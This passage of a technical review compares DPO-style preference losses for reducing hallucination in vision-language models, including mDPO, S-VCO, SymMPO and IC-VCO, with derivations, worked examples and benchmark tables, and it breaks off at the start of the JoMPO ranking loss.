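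Their ablation comes closer to doing so. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The run without the calibration loss uses standard DPO losses, except that it still balances the two kinds of pairs with CLIP scores.

| Training | POPE F1 | AMBER hallucination rate | HallusionBench, every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 36.4% | 13.9% |
| DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections | 86.4 | 34.5% | 16.7% |
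| P²-DPO without the calibration loss | 86.2 | 33.1% | 23.6% |
| Full P²-DPO | 87.4 | 29.3% | 26.4% |

(The paper's main comparison gives 26.7% for the full method on AMBER, without explaining the difference.)

On HallusionBench, the new pairs produce over three quarters of the full method's gain without the extra loss. This is the best evidence here that better pairs can help, though a general shift towards "yes" or "no" could also raise this score. On POPE and AMBER, the pairs alone produce less than half the gain, and on POPE they do no better than human corrections. Both kinds of pairs seem necessary, as removing either lowered the scores on all these tests.

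Two further experiments test the failures that P²-DPO targets. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photos, Zhang and colleagues divided the average attention inside the region containing the answer by the average attention outside it, and they report that this ratio rose from 14.7 to 18.7. Those figures match a single layer of the network, and the average over all layers rose only from 5.54 to 5.64. Among examples where the ratio was above 14, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.1% with P²-DPO and fell to 65.7% with DPO on human corrections. If each model's own attention determined which examples counted, these accuracies come from somewhat different sets of questions.

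In the noise experiment, P²-DPO scored over four points higher than the untrained model on POPE when the images had moderate Gaussian noise. It was already 2.3 points ahead on clean images, so about half of its lead on noisy images comes from extra robustness to a type of noise used in its training.

The gains on HallusionBench were smaller for newer models. The share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly in every version rose from 31.9% to 36.7%, compared with 35.0% after DPO on human corrections. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share rose from 28.1% to 30.1%, almost the same as the 29.9% from human corrections.

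## What does comparing two images for the same response add?

Even when two different responses are carefully paired, a model can still tell from the text alone which one is preferred. One way to avoid this is to keep the response fixed and change the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues do this in mDPO, which adds a comparison between two images to the ordinary DPO loss. The model receives the question "What fruit is in the bowl?" and the answer "lemons" twice, once with the original photo and once with a rejected image, such as a random crop of the photo. The added loss falls when "lemons" gains more probability with the original photo than with the rejected image.

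With $m$ for the original and $m'$ for the rejected image, the image-contrast loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m',q)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with a second image in place of the second response. It uses only the chosen response, so an existing preference dataset needs altered copies of its images but no new labels.

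Suppose the reference model gives "lemons" a probability of 0.6 with the original photo and 0.2 with the other image. The reference model already uses the photo, but the margin before training is zero because the loss measures only changes from the reference model. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.05, then at $\beta=1$ the margin is 1.79 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.154. If training instead multiplies both probabilities by 1.5, the changes cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. A learned preference for long or cautious responses therefore doesn't reduce the loss, provided it changes the response's log-probability equally under both images.

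The image comparison never sets "lemons" against "apples", and like DPO it doesn't stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore add it to the DPO loss and the anchor term, with equal weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

### Results on hallucination tests

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-v1.5-7B with DPO and with mDPO, using the same 10,000 Silkie pairs and the same settings.

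| Model | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object | AMBER coverage | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, untrained | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% | 64.9% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA, untrained | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% | 34.7% |
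| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% | 24.5% |

"Untrained" here means before preference training. mDPO did better than DPO on every hallucination measure in the table. For Bunny, the differences are too large to be due to chance. For LLaVA, the MMHalBench gain of 0.25 is about the size of the noise in a 96-question test, but the drop on Object HalBench is larger than noise.

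Most of Bunny's improvement depends on the image comparison. When Bunny was trained with the anchor but without the image comparison, it scored only 2.36 on MMHalBench, and 40.3% of its Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucinated object. That share was 34.3% with the image comparison but without the anchor.

Some of the improvement comes from mentioning fewer objects. Bunny's AMBER coverage was almost seven points lower with mDPO than with DPO, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues call a minor decrease. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 7.9% to 4.9%. By these figures, for every 100 objects the annotators listed, the mDPO model mentioned about seven fewer real objects and three fewer invented ones. LLaVA's coverage fell less and stayed slightly above that of the untrained model.

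Domain experts also compared the two Bunny models' answers on MMHalBench. They preferred DPO's answer on 11% of the questions and rated mDPO's as better or equally good on the remaining 89%.

About half of mDPO's gain over DPO for Bunny on this benchmark comes from the 12 questions with a false premise about the image. The average score on them was 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. This improvement doesn't seem to come from simply denying whatever a question presupposes without checking the photo, because that habit would lower scores on the other questions, and mDPO beat DPO on five of the other seven types. It did slightly worse on questions about the surroundings and about objects' attributes. DPO had already lowered Bunny's score on attributes, and mDPO lowered it slightly more, to 3.08, even though such questions seem to need close attention to the image.

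Wang, Zhou and colleagues also note that Bunny with mDPO scores 2.96 on MMHalBench, close to the 3.01 of Qwen-VL-Chat, a larger model trained with DPO on all 80,000 Silkie pairs. They take this to suggest that the right loss can matter more than the amount of data. But Qwen-VL-Chat already scored 2.89 before that training, so the comparison is better evidence of how little DPO added than of how the two losses compare.

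### The same loss with other data

Other groups have since trained mDPO as a baseline for their own methods, and their results are more mixed. Wu, Sun and colleagues trained two models with each loss, on VLFeedback pairs and on their own dataset of minimally different images. The table shows the average change from the base model across all their benchmark scores.

| Base model | Training data | DPO | mDPO |
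|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | +0.8% | +2.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Minimally different images | +7.5% | +1.4% |
| LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B | VLFeedback | −0.1% | +1.9% |
| LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B | Minimally different images | +4.7% | +4.7% |

mDPO helped when the training pairs were ordinary ones. When the two responses already contradicted each other about a visible detail, it added nothing for one model and did harm for the other. This is what one would expect if good response pairs and the image comparison partly do the same job, although that would not explain the harm.

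When LLaVA-1.5 was trained on VLFeedback, mDPO also did much worse than DPO on some tests, which the average doesn't show. Accuracy fell from 57.0% with DPO to 53.2% with mDPO on CVBench and from 54.3% to 50.3% on MMVP, the two tests of visual perception. It also fell from 49.2% to 41.7% on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in photos. On RealworldQA, another visual test, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, and the hallucination rate on MMHalBench fell from 65% to 57%, the same as the base model's. With the newer model, mDPO scored within about a point of DPO on all four accuracy tests.

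Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with both losses on 21,400 examples. The mDPO model answered 80.6% of AMBER's yes-or-no questions correctly, against 71.3% for DPO, and scored 2.71 on MMHalBench against 2.44. But on Object HalBench, 19.9% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 12.9% for DPO. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Liu, Song and colleagues suggest that their training captions lacked fine detail, which would hurt most on a test of long descriptions. DPO learned from the same captions, so this doesn't explain why it did better than mDPO on Object HalBench.

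In Deng and colleagues' experiments, mDPO scored higher overall than DPO in all four comparisons, which covered two base models and two sets of training images. The lead ranged from 0.16 to 1.62 points. On AMBER, accuracy on whether an object is present rose each time, while accuracy on relations between objects fell each time, by between 1.6 and 8 points. The image comparison may therefore teach a model more about which objects are there than about how they are arranged. However, mDPO adds the anchor along with the image term in all these comparisons, so we can't separate their effects.

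Later methods have kept the image comparison and changed the rest. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines it with the DPO loss and two finer text terms. One gives extra weight to the segments where the two responses differ, and the other works token by token. The rejected images are noisy copies of the originals, and there is no anchor. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues report that training on 5,000 RLHF-V examples with this method reduced hallucination on Object HalBench, relative to DPO, by 52.7% for Muffin (13 billion parameters) and 55.5% for LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion). These figures are for all the added terms together.

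Fu and colleagues also plotted the model's internal vectors for 150 images and for an accurate and a hallucinated description of each. The vectors of the images and their accurate descriptions were closer together after training with CHiP than after training with DPO. This is consistent with the model using the image better, but the vectors can be close even if the model's answer doesn't depend on the image.

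*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) applies the image comparison to two good responses per question: a reference answer and a corrected version of the model's own answer. It also keeps an anchor.

### Rejecting damaged images

Wu, Sun and colleagues object that the original image is always the preferred one and the rejected image is usually a cropped or noisy copy. A model can lower the loss by detecting the damage and making the response less likely whenever it finds any, without checking whether the image shows lemons.

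With a long response, this shortcut requires only a small change in each token's probability. Suppose the chosen description has 60 tokens and the model learns to make every token 15% less likely when the image looks damaged. The log-probability of the description then falls by 9.75 under the rejected image, and the word "lemons" contributes no more to that drop than the word "the". At $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.975 and the loss is 0.320, less than half its starting value.

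The rejected image may also still support the response. If the crop contains the lemons, "lemons" is right for both images, but the loss trains the model to give it a lower probability for the crop. Using a different real image may not solve this. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), which studies microscope slides of tissue, notes that a similar slide retrieved from a collection may have the same answer. It also rejects edited images, because nobody can faithfully edit slides that large. Its method uses a second real slide with the opposite verified finding.

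A model that reacts to damage in the image depends on that image, but the reaction is not causal use of it, because noise that leaves the lemons visible is an irrelevant feature.

But the shortcut alone can't explain mDPO's results. The benchmark photos are mostly intact, so a model that had learned only to recognise damage would answer questions about them much as before. Some rejected images may in fact remove the relevant evidence, and the model may learn from those. Training on poor images may also make the model less willing to name details in general, which would fit Bunny's lower coverage. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the hallucination scores.

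### The partition functions do not cancel

A different objection concerns the mathematics. Liu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both point out that the partition functions, which cancel in the DPO loss, do not cancel when the images differ. Write $u$ for the margin in the image-contrast loss, meaning everything inside the brackets. Applying the formula for the reward to the chosen response under each image and subtracting gives

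$$r(m,q,y_w)-r(m',q,y_w)=u+\beta\log\frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}$$

The image-contrast loss uses $u$ and omits the last term. The two sums generally differ because the reference model assigns the responses different probabilities under the two images, even if the reward is the same for both.

To see what can go wrong in the lemons example, suppose "lemons" and "apples" are the only responses and $\beta=1$. Let the reward be 0 for "lemons" and $\log 4$ for "apples", whatever the image shows. The best policy for this image-blind reward multiplies the odds of "apples" by 4 under both images.

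| | True photo | Other image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of "lemons" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Partition function $Z$ | 0.6 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.2 | 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4 |
| New probability of "lemons" | 0.6 / 2.2 = 0.27 | 0.2 / 3.4 = 0.06 |
| Log-ratio for "lemons" | −0.788 | −1.224 |

The margin $u$ is −0.788 + 1.224, which gives 0.435 when computed from the unrounded values. The loss is 0.499, below the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing, even though "lemons" has become much less likely for the photo that shows lemons. Adding the omitted term, $\log(2.2/3.4)=-0.435$, makes the difference in reward exactly zero, as it should be for a reward that ignores the image.

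The margin is positive because probabilities must sum to one. When "apples" becomes more likely, "lemons" loses a larger share of its probability under the image where "apples" was already more common. "Lemons" loses 71% under the other image and 55% under the true photo, and this difference counts as progress under the loss.

This effect is limited because "apples" is only twice as likely under the other image as under the true photo. However strongly the model comes to favour "apples", $u$ stays below $\log 2$ and the loss stays above 0.405. At $\beta=0.1$, the same change in the odds gives a margin of only 0.044. The effect could be larger for whole descriptions, because their probabilities can differ far more between two images than those of these one-word answers.

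The other terms in mDPO's loss also penalize this change. In this example, the DPO loss for "lemons" over "apples" rises to 1.609 and the anchor term rises to 1.163. The total loss rises from 2.079 to 3.271, so training would not move in this direction.

They give less protection against a third response, such as "fruit". Suppose the reference answers "lemons" with probability 0.9 for the photo and 0.2 for a blurred copy, and nearly all the remaining probability is on "fruit". Multiplying the odds of "fruit" by 4 leaves the odds of "lemons" over "apples" unchanged, so the DPO loss stays at 0.693. The anchor term rises to 0.833, but the image-contrast loss falls to 0.324. The total drops to 1.850, even though the probability of "lemons" for the clear photo has fallen from 0.9 to 0.69. A model can reach a lower total by using the photo, so this example shows only that the change can lower the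 total loss, not that training will produce it.

### How much does the omitted term matter?

Liu and colleagues work out what the term does to a training step. They treat it as a constant $c$ for each pair of images, fixed by the true reward. The gradient of the complete loss is then

$$-\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla_\theta u$$

and leaving out the term replaces the weight with $\sigma(-u)$. The direction of the step for that pair stays the same, and only its size changes. At the start of training, when $u$ is zero, every pair has a weight of 0.5. With the term included, the weight would be 0.05 for a pair with $c=3$ and 0.95 for one with $c=-3$. Liu and colleagues argue that equal weights make the model attend too much to some images and too little to others.

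Including such a constant wouldn't block the shortcut with the apples, though. The complete loss also falls whenever $u$ rises, and $u$ rises when "apples" becomes more likely under both images. Because the original image wins every comparison in mDPO's data, both versions of the loss keep falling however large $u$ becomes.

The omitted constant also cannot be determined from the model. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one image changes that image's $Z$ but not the best policy, because the policy depends only on how the responses to that image compare. Many rewards therefore fit the same policy, and each gives a different value for the constant. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) starts with people comparing two images for the same question and answer, and uses a Bradley-Terry model to link their choices to a reward for the image, question and answer together. Such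 a preference is meaningful, but replacing the reward with the policy's log-ratio brings back the two images' partition functions.

One can also justify the image-contrast loss without deriving it from DPO or using a partition function. Someone who knows the model's probabilities and reads the answer "lemons" can calculate the odds that the model was given one of two equally likely images rather than the other. Under the reference model, these odds are 0.6 to 0.2, or 3 to 1, in favour of the true photo. The margin $u$ is $\beta$ times the change in the logarithm of the odds from the reference model to the trained one. The loss therefore rewards the model for making its response a better clue to the image, which is a reasonable goal for a model that ignores its images.

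This reading also shows that the loss, being contrastive, can improve even as the right answer becomes less likely. In the example with the apples, the odds rise from 3 to 4.6, so "lemons" becomes a better clue to the photo even though the model is less likely to give that answer when shown it. mDPO relies on its other two terms to keep the right answer likely.

Deng and colleagues tried to measure the harm done by the mismatch. They replaced the DPO loss, which compares two responses under one image, with the image-contrast loss, which compares one response under two images. The overall score fell by 1.97 points when a text-to-image model generated the contrasting images, and by 0.56 points when those images were edited copies of the originals.

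This replacement changes both what the model learns to compare and whether the partition functions cancel. The image-contrast loss alone never trains the model to choose "lemons" over "apples" for a given photo, which is the choice most benchmark questions test, so a model trained with it could score lower even if the omitted term were zero. Plain DPO was also a strong baseline here, because each image in the data has its own correct response, which can serve as the rejected response for the other image.

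Another test put both images in the input, with an instruction to answer about the first or the second. Comparing the same response under the two instructions, instead of two responses under one instruction, again lowered the score, but by less. Deng and colleagues suggest that changing the instruction disturbs the model's probabilities less than swapping the image does. That would be consistent with the partition term being harmful, but this test has the same confound.

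A cleaner experiment would keep the image comparison and restore the omitted term. This seems feasible for one-word answers, because one could train a separate reward model on images, questions and answers, then sum its exponentiated scores over the possible answers. Deng and colleagues consider the term difficult to estimate directly for open-ended responses, where the sum runs over every text the model could write.

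## What changes when each response is right for one image and wrong for the other?

In mDPO's image comparison, the original photo is always the preferred one. Symmetric methods also give the second photo a correct answer, so each photo and each response is preferred once and rejected once. For the question "What fruit is in the bowl?", let $m$ be the photo of lemons, $m'$ the photo of apples, $y$ the answer "lemons" and $y'$ the answer "apples". A model that only learns to favour one of the words, or one of the photos, does better on one side of the comparison and worse on the other.

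The formulas below write $\hat r(y\mid m)$ for the implicit reward of response $y$ when the model receives photo $m$.

### Comparing the two answers under each photo

The simplest symmetric loss is the core of SymMPO, the method of Liu and colleagues. It compares the two answers once under each photo:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y\mid m)-\hat r(y'\mid m)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y'\mid m')-\hat r(y\mid m')\big)$$

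Both responses in the first comparison answer the question about $m$, so $Z(m,q)$ cancels. In the second comparison $Z(m',q)$ cancels for the same reason. This is plain DPO on balanced data, as in the earlier example of swapped photos. An image-blind reward gives the two comparisons opposite margins, so the pair loss can't fall below its value before training, $2\log 2\approx 1.386$. (The bound isn't in the paper, but it follows directly from the formula.)

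The loss even penalises an image-blind change that would correct the model's answers. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of "lemons" over "apples" are +5 for the photo of lemons and +1 for the photo of apples, so it answers "lemons" to both. Lowering both log-odds by 3 gives +2 and −2, which makes both answers right. But at $\beta=0.1$ the margins are −0.3 and 0.3, and the loss rises to 1.409. Making the photo count for more, so that the log-odds become +8 and −2, also corrects the answers but lowers the loss to 1.109. So balanced DPO trains the model to let the photo outweigh the language prior, rather than correcting the prior directly.

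Liu and colleagues add a term that makes the two margins equal. With $\Delta$ for a margin divided by $\beta$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}=\big(\Delta(m)-\Delta(m')\big)^2$$

The stated reason for the term is that the photos are nearly identical, so the right answer should win by a similar amount each time. That is doubtful if the lemons are in plain view and the apples are half hidden, or if the reference model already handles one photo much better than the other. A better argument is that the term penalises exactly the part of the change that ignores the photo. If training shifts the log-odds of "lemons" by the same amount $t$ under both photos, on top of whatever the photos contribute, then one $\Delta$ gains $t$, the other loses $t$, and the term equals $4t^2$. With the paper's weights, this penalty starts about a third as strong as the pair loss's own resistance to such a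 shift, but it doesn't weaken as the margins grow.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SymMPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}+\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}+\eta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

where $\lambda=0.5$, $\gamma=0.0001$ and $\eta=1$, and the anchor covers the right answer for each photo. The first term is ordinary one-sided DPO. It compares the right response to $m$ with a false one, which a language model writes from claims that contradict a caption of the photo. Text cues can still lower that term, so the floor of 1.386 applies to the pair loss and not to the total.

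### Comparing the two photos under each answer

S-VCO, from Wu and colleagues, keeps the response fixed and changes the image, as mDPO does. It doesn't compare the two photos directly. It compares each with a prompt that contains no image, written $\varnothing$ here. For "lemons", the two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m,y)=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y\mid m)-\hat r(y\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

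$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m',y)=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y\mid\varnothing)-\hat r(y\mid m')\big)$$

The attend term falls when "lemons" gains more probability with the photo of lemons than with no photo. The reject term falls when "lemons" gains more with no photo than with the photo of apples. If the values with the two photos are fixed, the sum of the terms is lowest when the value with no photo is halfway between them.

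The full loss adds a flipped copy, in which "apples" is the response and the photos swap roles:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{S\text{-}VCO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m,y)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m',y)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m',y')+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m,y')$$

Every term compares two different inputs, so $Z$ does not cancel within any term, but the remaining partition functions cancel across the four terms. The following derivation is not in the paper. Under an image-blind reward $r(q,y)$, the implicit reward of a response is $r(q,y)-\beta\log Z$, where $Z$ depends on the input the model receives. The reward $r(q,y)$ cancels within each term, leaving only a ratio of partition functions. The table gives these ratios and their values for the image-blind reward from the mDPO example, which multiplies the odds of "apples" by 4. The reference probability of "lemons" is 0.6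 with the photo of lemons, 0.2 with the photo of apples and 0.4 with no photo. The values of $Z$ at $\beta=1$ are therefore 2.2, 3.4 and 2.8, respectively.

| Term | Quantity inside $\sigma$ | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend, "lemons" | $\beta\log\,[Z(\varnothing)/Z(m)]$ | 0.241 | 0.580 |
| Reject, "lemons" | $\beta\log\,[Z(m')/Z(\varnothing)]$ | 0.194 | 0.601 |
| Attend, "apples" | $\beta\log\,[Z(\varnothing)/Z(m')]$ | −0.194 | 0.795 |
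| Reject, "apples" | $\beta\log\,[Z(m)/Z(\varnothing)]$ | −0.241 | 0.821 |

The four quantities always sum to zero and $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so their total loss is at least $4\log 2\approx 2.773$, the loss before training. In the example, the total is 2.797. A one-sided loss, which omits the flipped copy, would fall from 1.386 to 1.181, so training would reward this image-blind change.

The cancellation requires the same $\beta$ in the attend and reject terms. The paper allows two different values but sets both to 0.1. With unequal values, the sum is generally not zero and the floor no longer holds.

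For any model, whether or not it uses the image, the four quantities add up to the sum of SymMPO's two margins, because the no-image terms cancel and the remaining terms can be grouped by photo instead of by response. Both methods therefore reward the same total but divide it differently.

S-VCO never compares "lemons" with "apples" for the same photo. If training makes "apples" more likely relative to "lemons" by the same factor with either photo and with none, the pair loss in SymMPO rises, but the S-VCO loss changes only through the leftover $Z$ terms. S-VCO also has no anchor, so little in its loss stops the model's general preference between the two words from drifting.

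### Which shortcuts symmetry removes

A symmetric loss also keeps the model from doing better just by reacting to signs that an image is damaged or edited. Suppose the photo of apples is an edited copy, and the model learns to make any detailed answer less likely when a photo looks edited. If "lemons" and "apples" lose the same amount of log-probability under $m'$, SymMPO's margins don't change. In S-VCO, the drop improves the reject term for "lemons" and worsens the attend term for "apples" by the same amount.

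Symmetry rules out only shortcuts that rely on the text alone or on the image alone. A model could still combine cues from both, as in the earlier example of the wooden and white tables. If every edited photo shows the less common fruit, the model can give the common answer for photos that look real and the uncommon one for photos that look edited.

The second image must also have a right answer. Liu and colleagues tried several kinds of second image, and SymMPO did better than mDPO with all of them except plain black ones. Neither "apples" nor any other answer about the fruit is correct for a black image, so half of the symmetric comparison is meaningless. mDPO doesn't have this problem because it needs no answer for the second image.

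### How much S-VCO gains over DPO

Wu and colleagues trained models with S-VCO and with DPO on the same set of about 11,000 pairs of minimally different images. The table shows some of their results, and its last row gives the average change over all nine measures.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | DPO | S-VCO | LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, untrained | DPO | S-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench hallucination rate | 57% | 53% | 46% | 46% | 38% | 35% |
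| CVBench accuracy | 59.3 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.0 |
| MMVP accuracy | 56.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| TextVQA accuracy | 46.4 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
| LLaVABench score | 61.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| Average change | | +7.5% | +12.2% | | +4.7% | +8.6% |

S-VCO has a better average than DPO with both models, but most of its lead comes from one small test, MMHalBench. This test appears in the average twice, as a score and as a hallucination rate, and accounts for 63% of the lead with the first model and 56% with the second. On the other seven measures, the first model improved by 9.0% with S-VCO and 6.8% with DPO.

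Both figures are probably too high, because the results come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by its average on these same benchmarks. At the stated batch size and saving interval, each run had about 22 checkpoints to choose from. mDPO's small gain with LLaVA-1.5 on these images isn't quite comparable with the other methods' results, because Wu and colleagues had to lower mDPO's learning rate to a tenth of the others' to keep training stable.

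Two of the paper's ablations, both on LLaVA-Next-Interleave, help show whether symmetry is responsible for the gain. Without the flipped copy, the average improvement fell from 8.6% to 6.0%, MMHalBench hallucinations rose from 35% to 39%, and RealworldQA accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. But the flipped copy also doubles the number of responses the model learns from, so more data could explain part of the difference. Supervised tuning on both photos with their right answers used all of those responses and left the model 2.0% worse than before, so the gain evidently required the comparisons as well as the correct answers.

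The S-VCO experiments don't include DPO trained on every pair in both directions, which would separate the effect of S-VCO's loss from that of balanced data. Only the supervised run is described as using a doubled dataset, so the DPO baseline was probably trained on each pair in one direction. Deng and colleagues later compared S-VCO with DPO trained in both directions on the same data, and S-VCO scored 0.3 to 1.0 points higher overall.

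Wu and colleagues also report that S-VCO helped most on benchmarks where the model depended most on the image before S-VCO training, judged by how much its score dropped when the image was missing. This is the pattern one would hope for, but the three benchmarks they single out as highly dependent (LLaVABench, MMVet and MMHalBench) are also the ones where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers. A change in writing style that GPT-4 prefers would produce the same pattern.

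### Which part of SymMPO does the work

In the main SymMPO experiments, the second photo is the one in the rest of the dataset most similar to the first. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each of the last three rows gives the results of training with one term removed from the full loss.

| | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object | AMBER accuracy |
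|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.44 | 49.0% | 12.9% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 50.0% | 19.9% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% |
| Without the pair loss | 2.53 | 50.0% | 18.1% | 81.7% |
| Without the margin term | 2.40 | 54.2% | 21.1% | 82.0% |
| Without the anchor | 2.39 | 59.4% | 21.6% | 79.5% |

SymMPO scores better than mDPO on all four measures, mostly by small margins, but both do worse than plain DPO on Object HalBench. The pattern is the same for the 13-billion-parameter model, where 20.4% of descriptions contain a hallucinated object after SymMPO, compared with 15.4% after DPO.

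AMBER accuracy is 11.3 points higher with SymMPO than with DPO, but 10.4 of those points remain without the pair loss, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the symmetric comparison. The anchor may account for at least part of the gain, because it trains the model on the right response for both images. But removing the anchor alone lowers accuracy by only about three points, so the terms seem able to compensate for one another.

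The pair loss matters more on MMHalBench, where removing it lowers the score by 0.36. Removing either of the other terms lowers the score by about 0.5. It is odd that the margin term matters more than the pair loss it is meant to support, but with only 96 questions, the order may be due to chance. On HallusionBench, SymMPO answered every question about an image correctly for 13.6% of the images, compared with 7.8% for DPO and 11.6% for the untrained model. With the larger model, SymMPO barely improves on DPO (11.0% against 10.7%).

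### Putting both photos in one prompt

Deng and colleagues also want the model to compare the photos, but without the leftover $Z$. Their method, IC-VCO, puts both photos in one prompt and adds an instruction, such as "respond based on the first image". Let $q_1$ be the question with the instruction that points to the lemons, and $q_2$ the question with the instruction that points to the apples. The model's implied probability that "lemons" beats "apples" under $q_1$ is

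$$p_{\mathrm{two}}=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,m',q_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,m',q_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid m,m',q_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid m,m',q_1)}\right)$$

and the loss is $-\log p_{\mathrm{two}}$. Both responses follow the same two photos and the same instruction, so $Z(m,m',q_1)$ cancels. A second loss uses $q_2$ and prefers "apples", and there $Z(m,m',q_2)$ cancels.

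Here too, a model that ignores which photo the instruction names gives the two comparisons opposite margins, so the sum of their losses can't fall below $2\log 2$. IC-VCO also shuffles the order of the photos. If the original photo always came first, the model could learn from the text alone to associate the word "first" with that photo's answer.

MIA-DPO, an earlier method, also put several images in a DPO prompt, but the added images were unrelated and the model had to ignore them. When Deng and colleagues had a vision-language model check 100 of MIA-DPO's examples, only 21 could be reversed so that the rejected response became right for another image in the prompt.

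People usually ask about one photo at a time, so IC-VCO also trains with ordinary single-photo DPO in both directions. For edited photos, this part scores only the words that describe the edit. A distillation term then passes the two-photo preference to the single-photo case. If $p_{\mathrm{one}}$ is the implied probability that "lemons" beats "apples" given only the photo of lemons, the term is

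$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distil}}=-\big[p_{\mathrm{two}}\log p_{\mathrm{one}}+(1-p_{\mathrm{two}})\log(1-p_{\mathrm{one}})\big]$$

It applies only if $p_{\mathrm{two}}$ is above 0.5 and $p_{\mathrm{one}}$ is below $p_{\mathrm{two}}$. The optimiser treats $p_{\mathrm{two}}$ as a constant, so the two-photo preference doesn't move towards the weaker $p_{\mathrm{one}}$.

The distillation term can have only a small effect. The ordinary DPO loss pushes the single-photo margin up with strength $1-p_{\mathrm{one}}$, and the distillation term also pushes it up, with the smaller strength $p_{\mathrm{two}}-p_{\mathrm{one}}$. The paper weights the two losses at 1.75 and 0.3, respectively, so distillation strengthens the push by at most 17%. With $p_{\mathrm{two}}=0.8$ and $p_{\mathrm{one}}=0.6$, it adds about 9%. The distillation term gives somewhat more weight to pairs that the model orders more confidently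 with both photos than with one.

The ablations on LLaVA-Next-Interleave are consistent with this. Only the anchor made a large difference to the overall score across five benchmarks. That score was 59.14 for the untrained model and 63.35 for the full method with edited photos. It was 63.04 without distillation and 63.10 without the restriction to edited words. Changing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.7 moved the score by up to 0.23, so differences of about 0.3 are hard to tell from noise.

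Removing the whole single-photo part lowered the score to 62.69, still 3.55 points above the untrained model. So the model could apply what it learned from pairs of photos to questions about a single photo. Some of the 3.55-point gain may come from the supervised tuning on correct responses before preference training.

IC-VCO scored highest overall in all four of the paper's comparisons with other methods, by 0.26 to 1.24 points. But with edited photos, its accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations between objects fell from 74.5% before training to 70.5% after. Deng and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few edits to relations.

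The two-photo comparison also depends on the order of the photos. Over the last 100 training steps, the model ranked the two responses correctly 8.4 percentage points more often when the instruction pointed to the second photo than when it pointed to the first, and distillation was active 12.7 points more often. The single-photo preference differed by only 0.6 points between the two cases. Random ordering averages out some of the bias, and a term that enlarges the push by at most 17% can pass on little of it.

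### Ranking the right photo, no photo and the wrong photo

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) combines ordinary DPO on the responses with a comparison of the two images, and adds a term that compares the matching image with no image.

JoMPO, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, introduced, also uses both kinds of comparison. It adds SymMPO's two DPO comparisons to a ranking of three inputs for each response. For "lemons", the photo of lemons should come first, no photo second and the photo of apples last. With $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for the implicit rewards of "lemons" under these inputs, the ranking loss is

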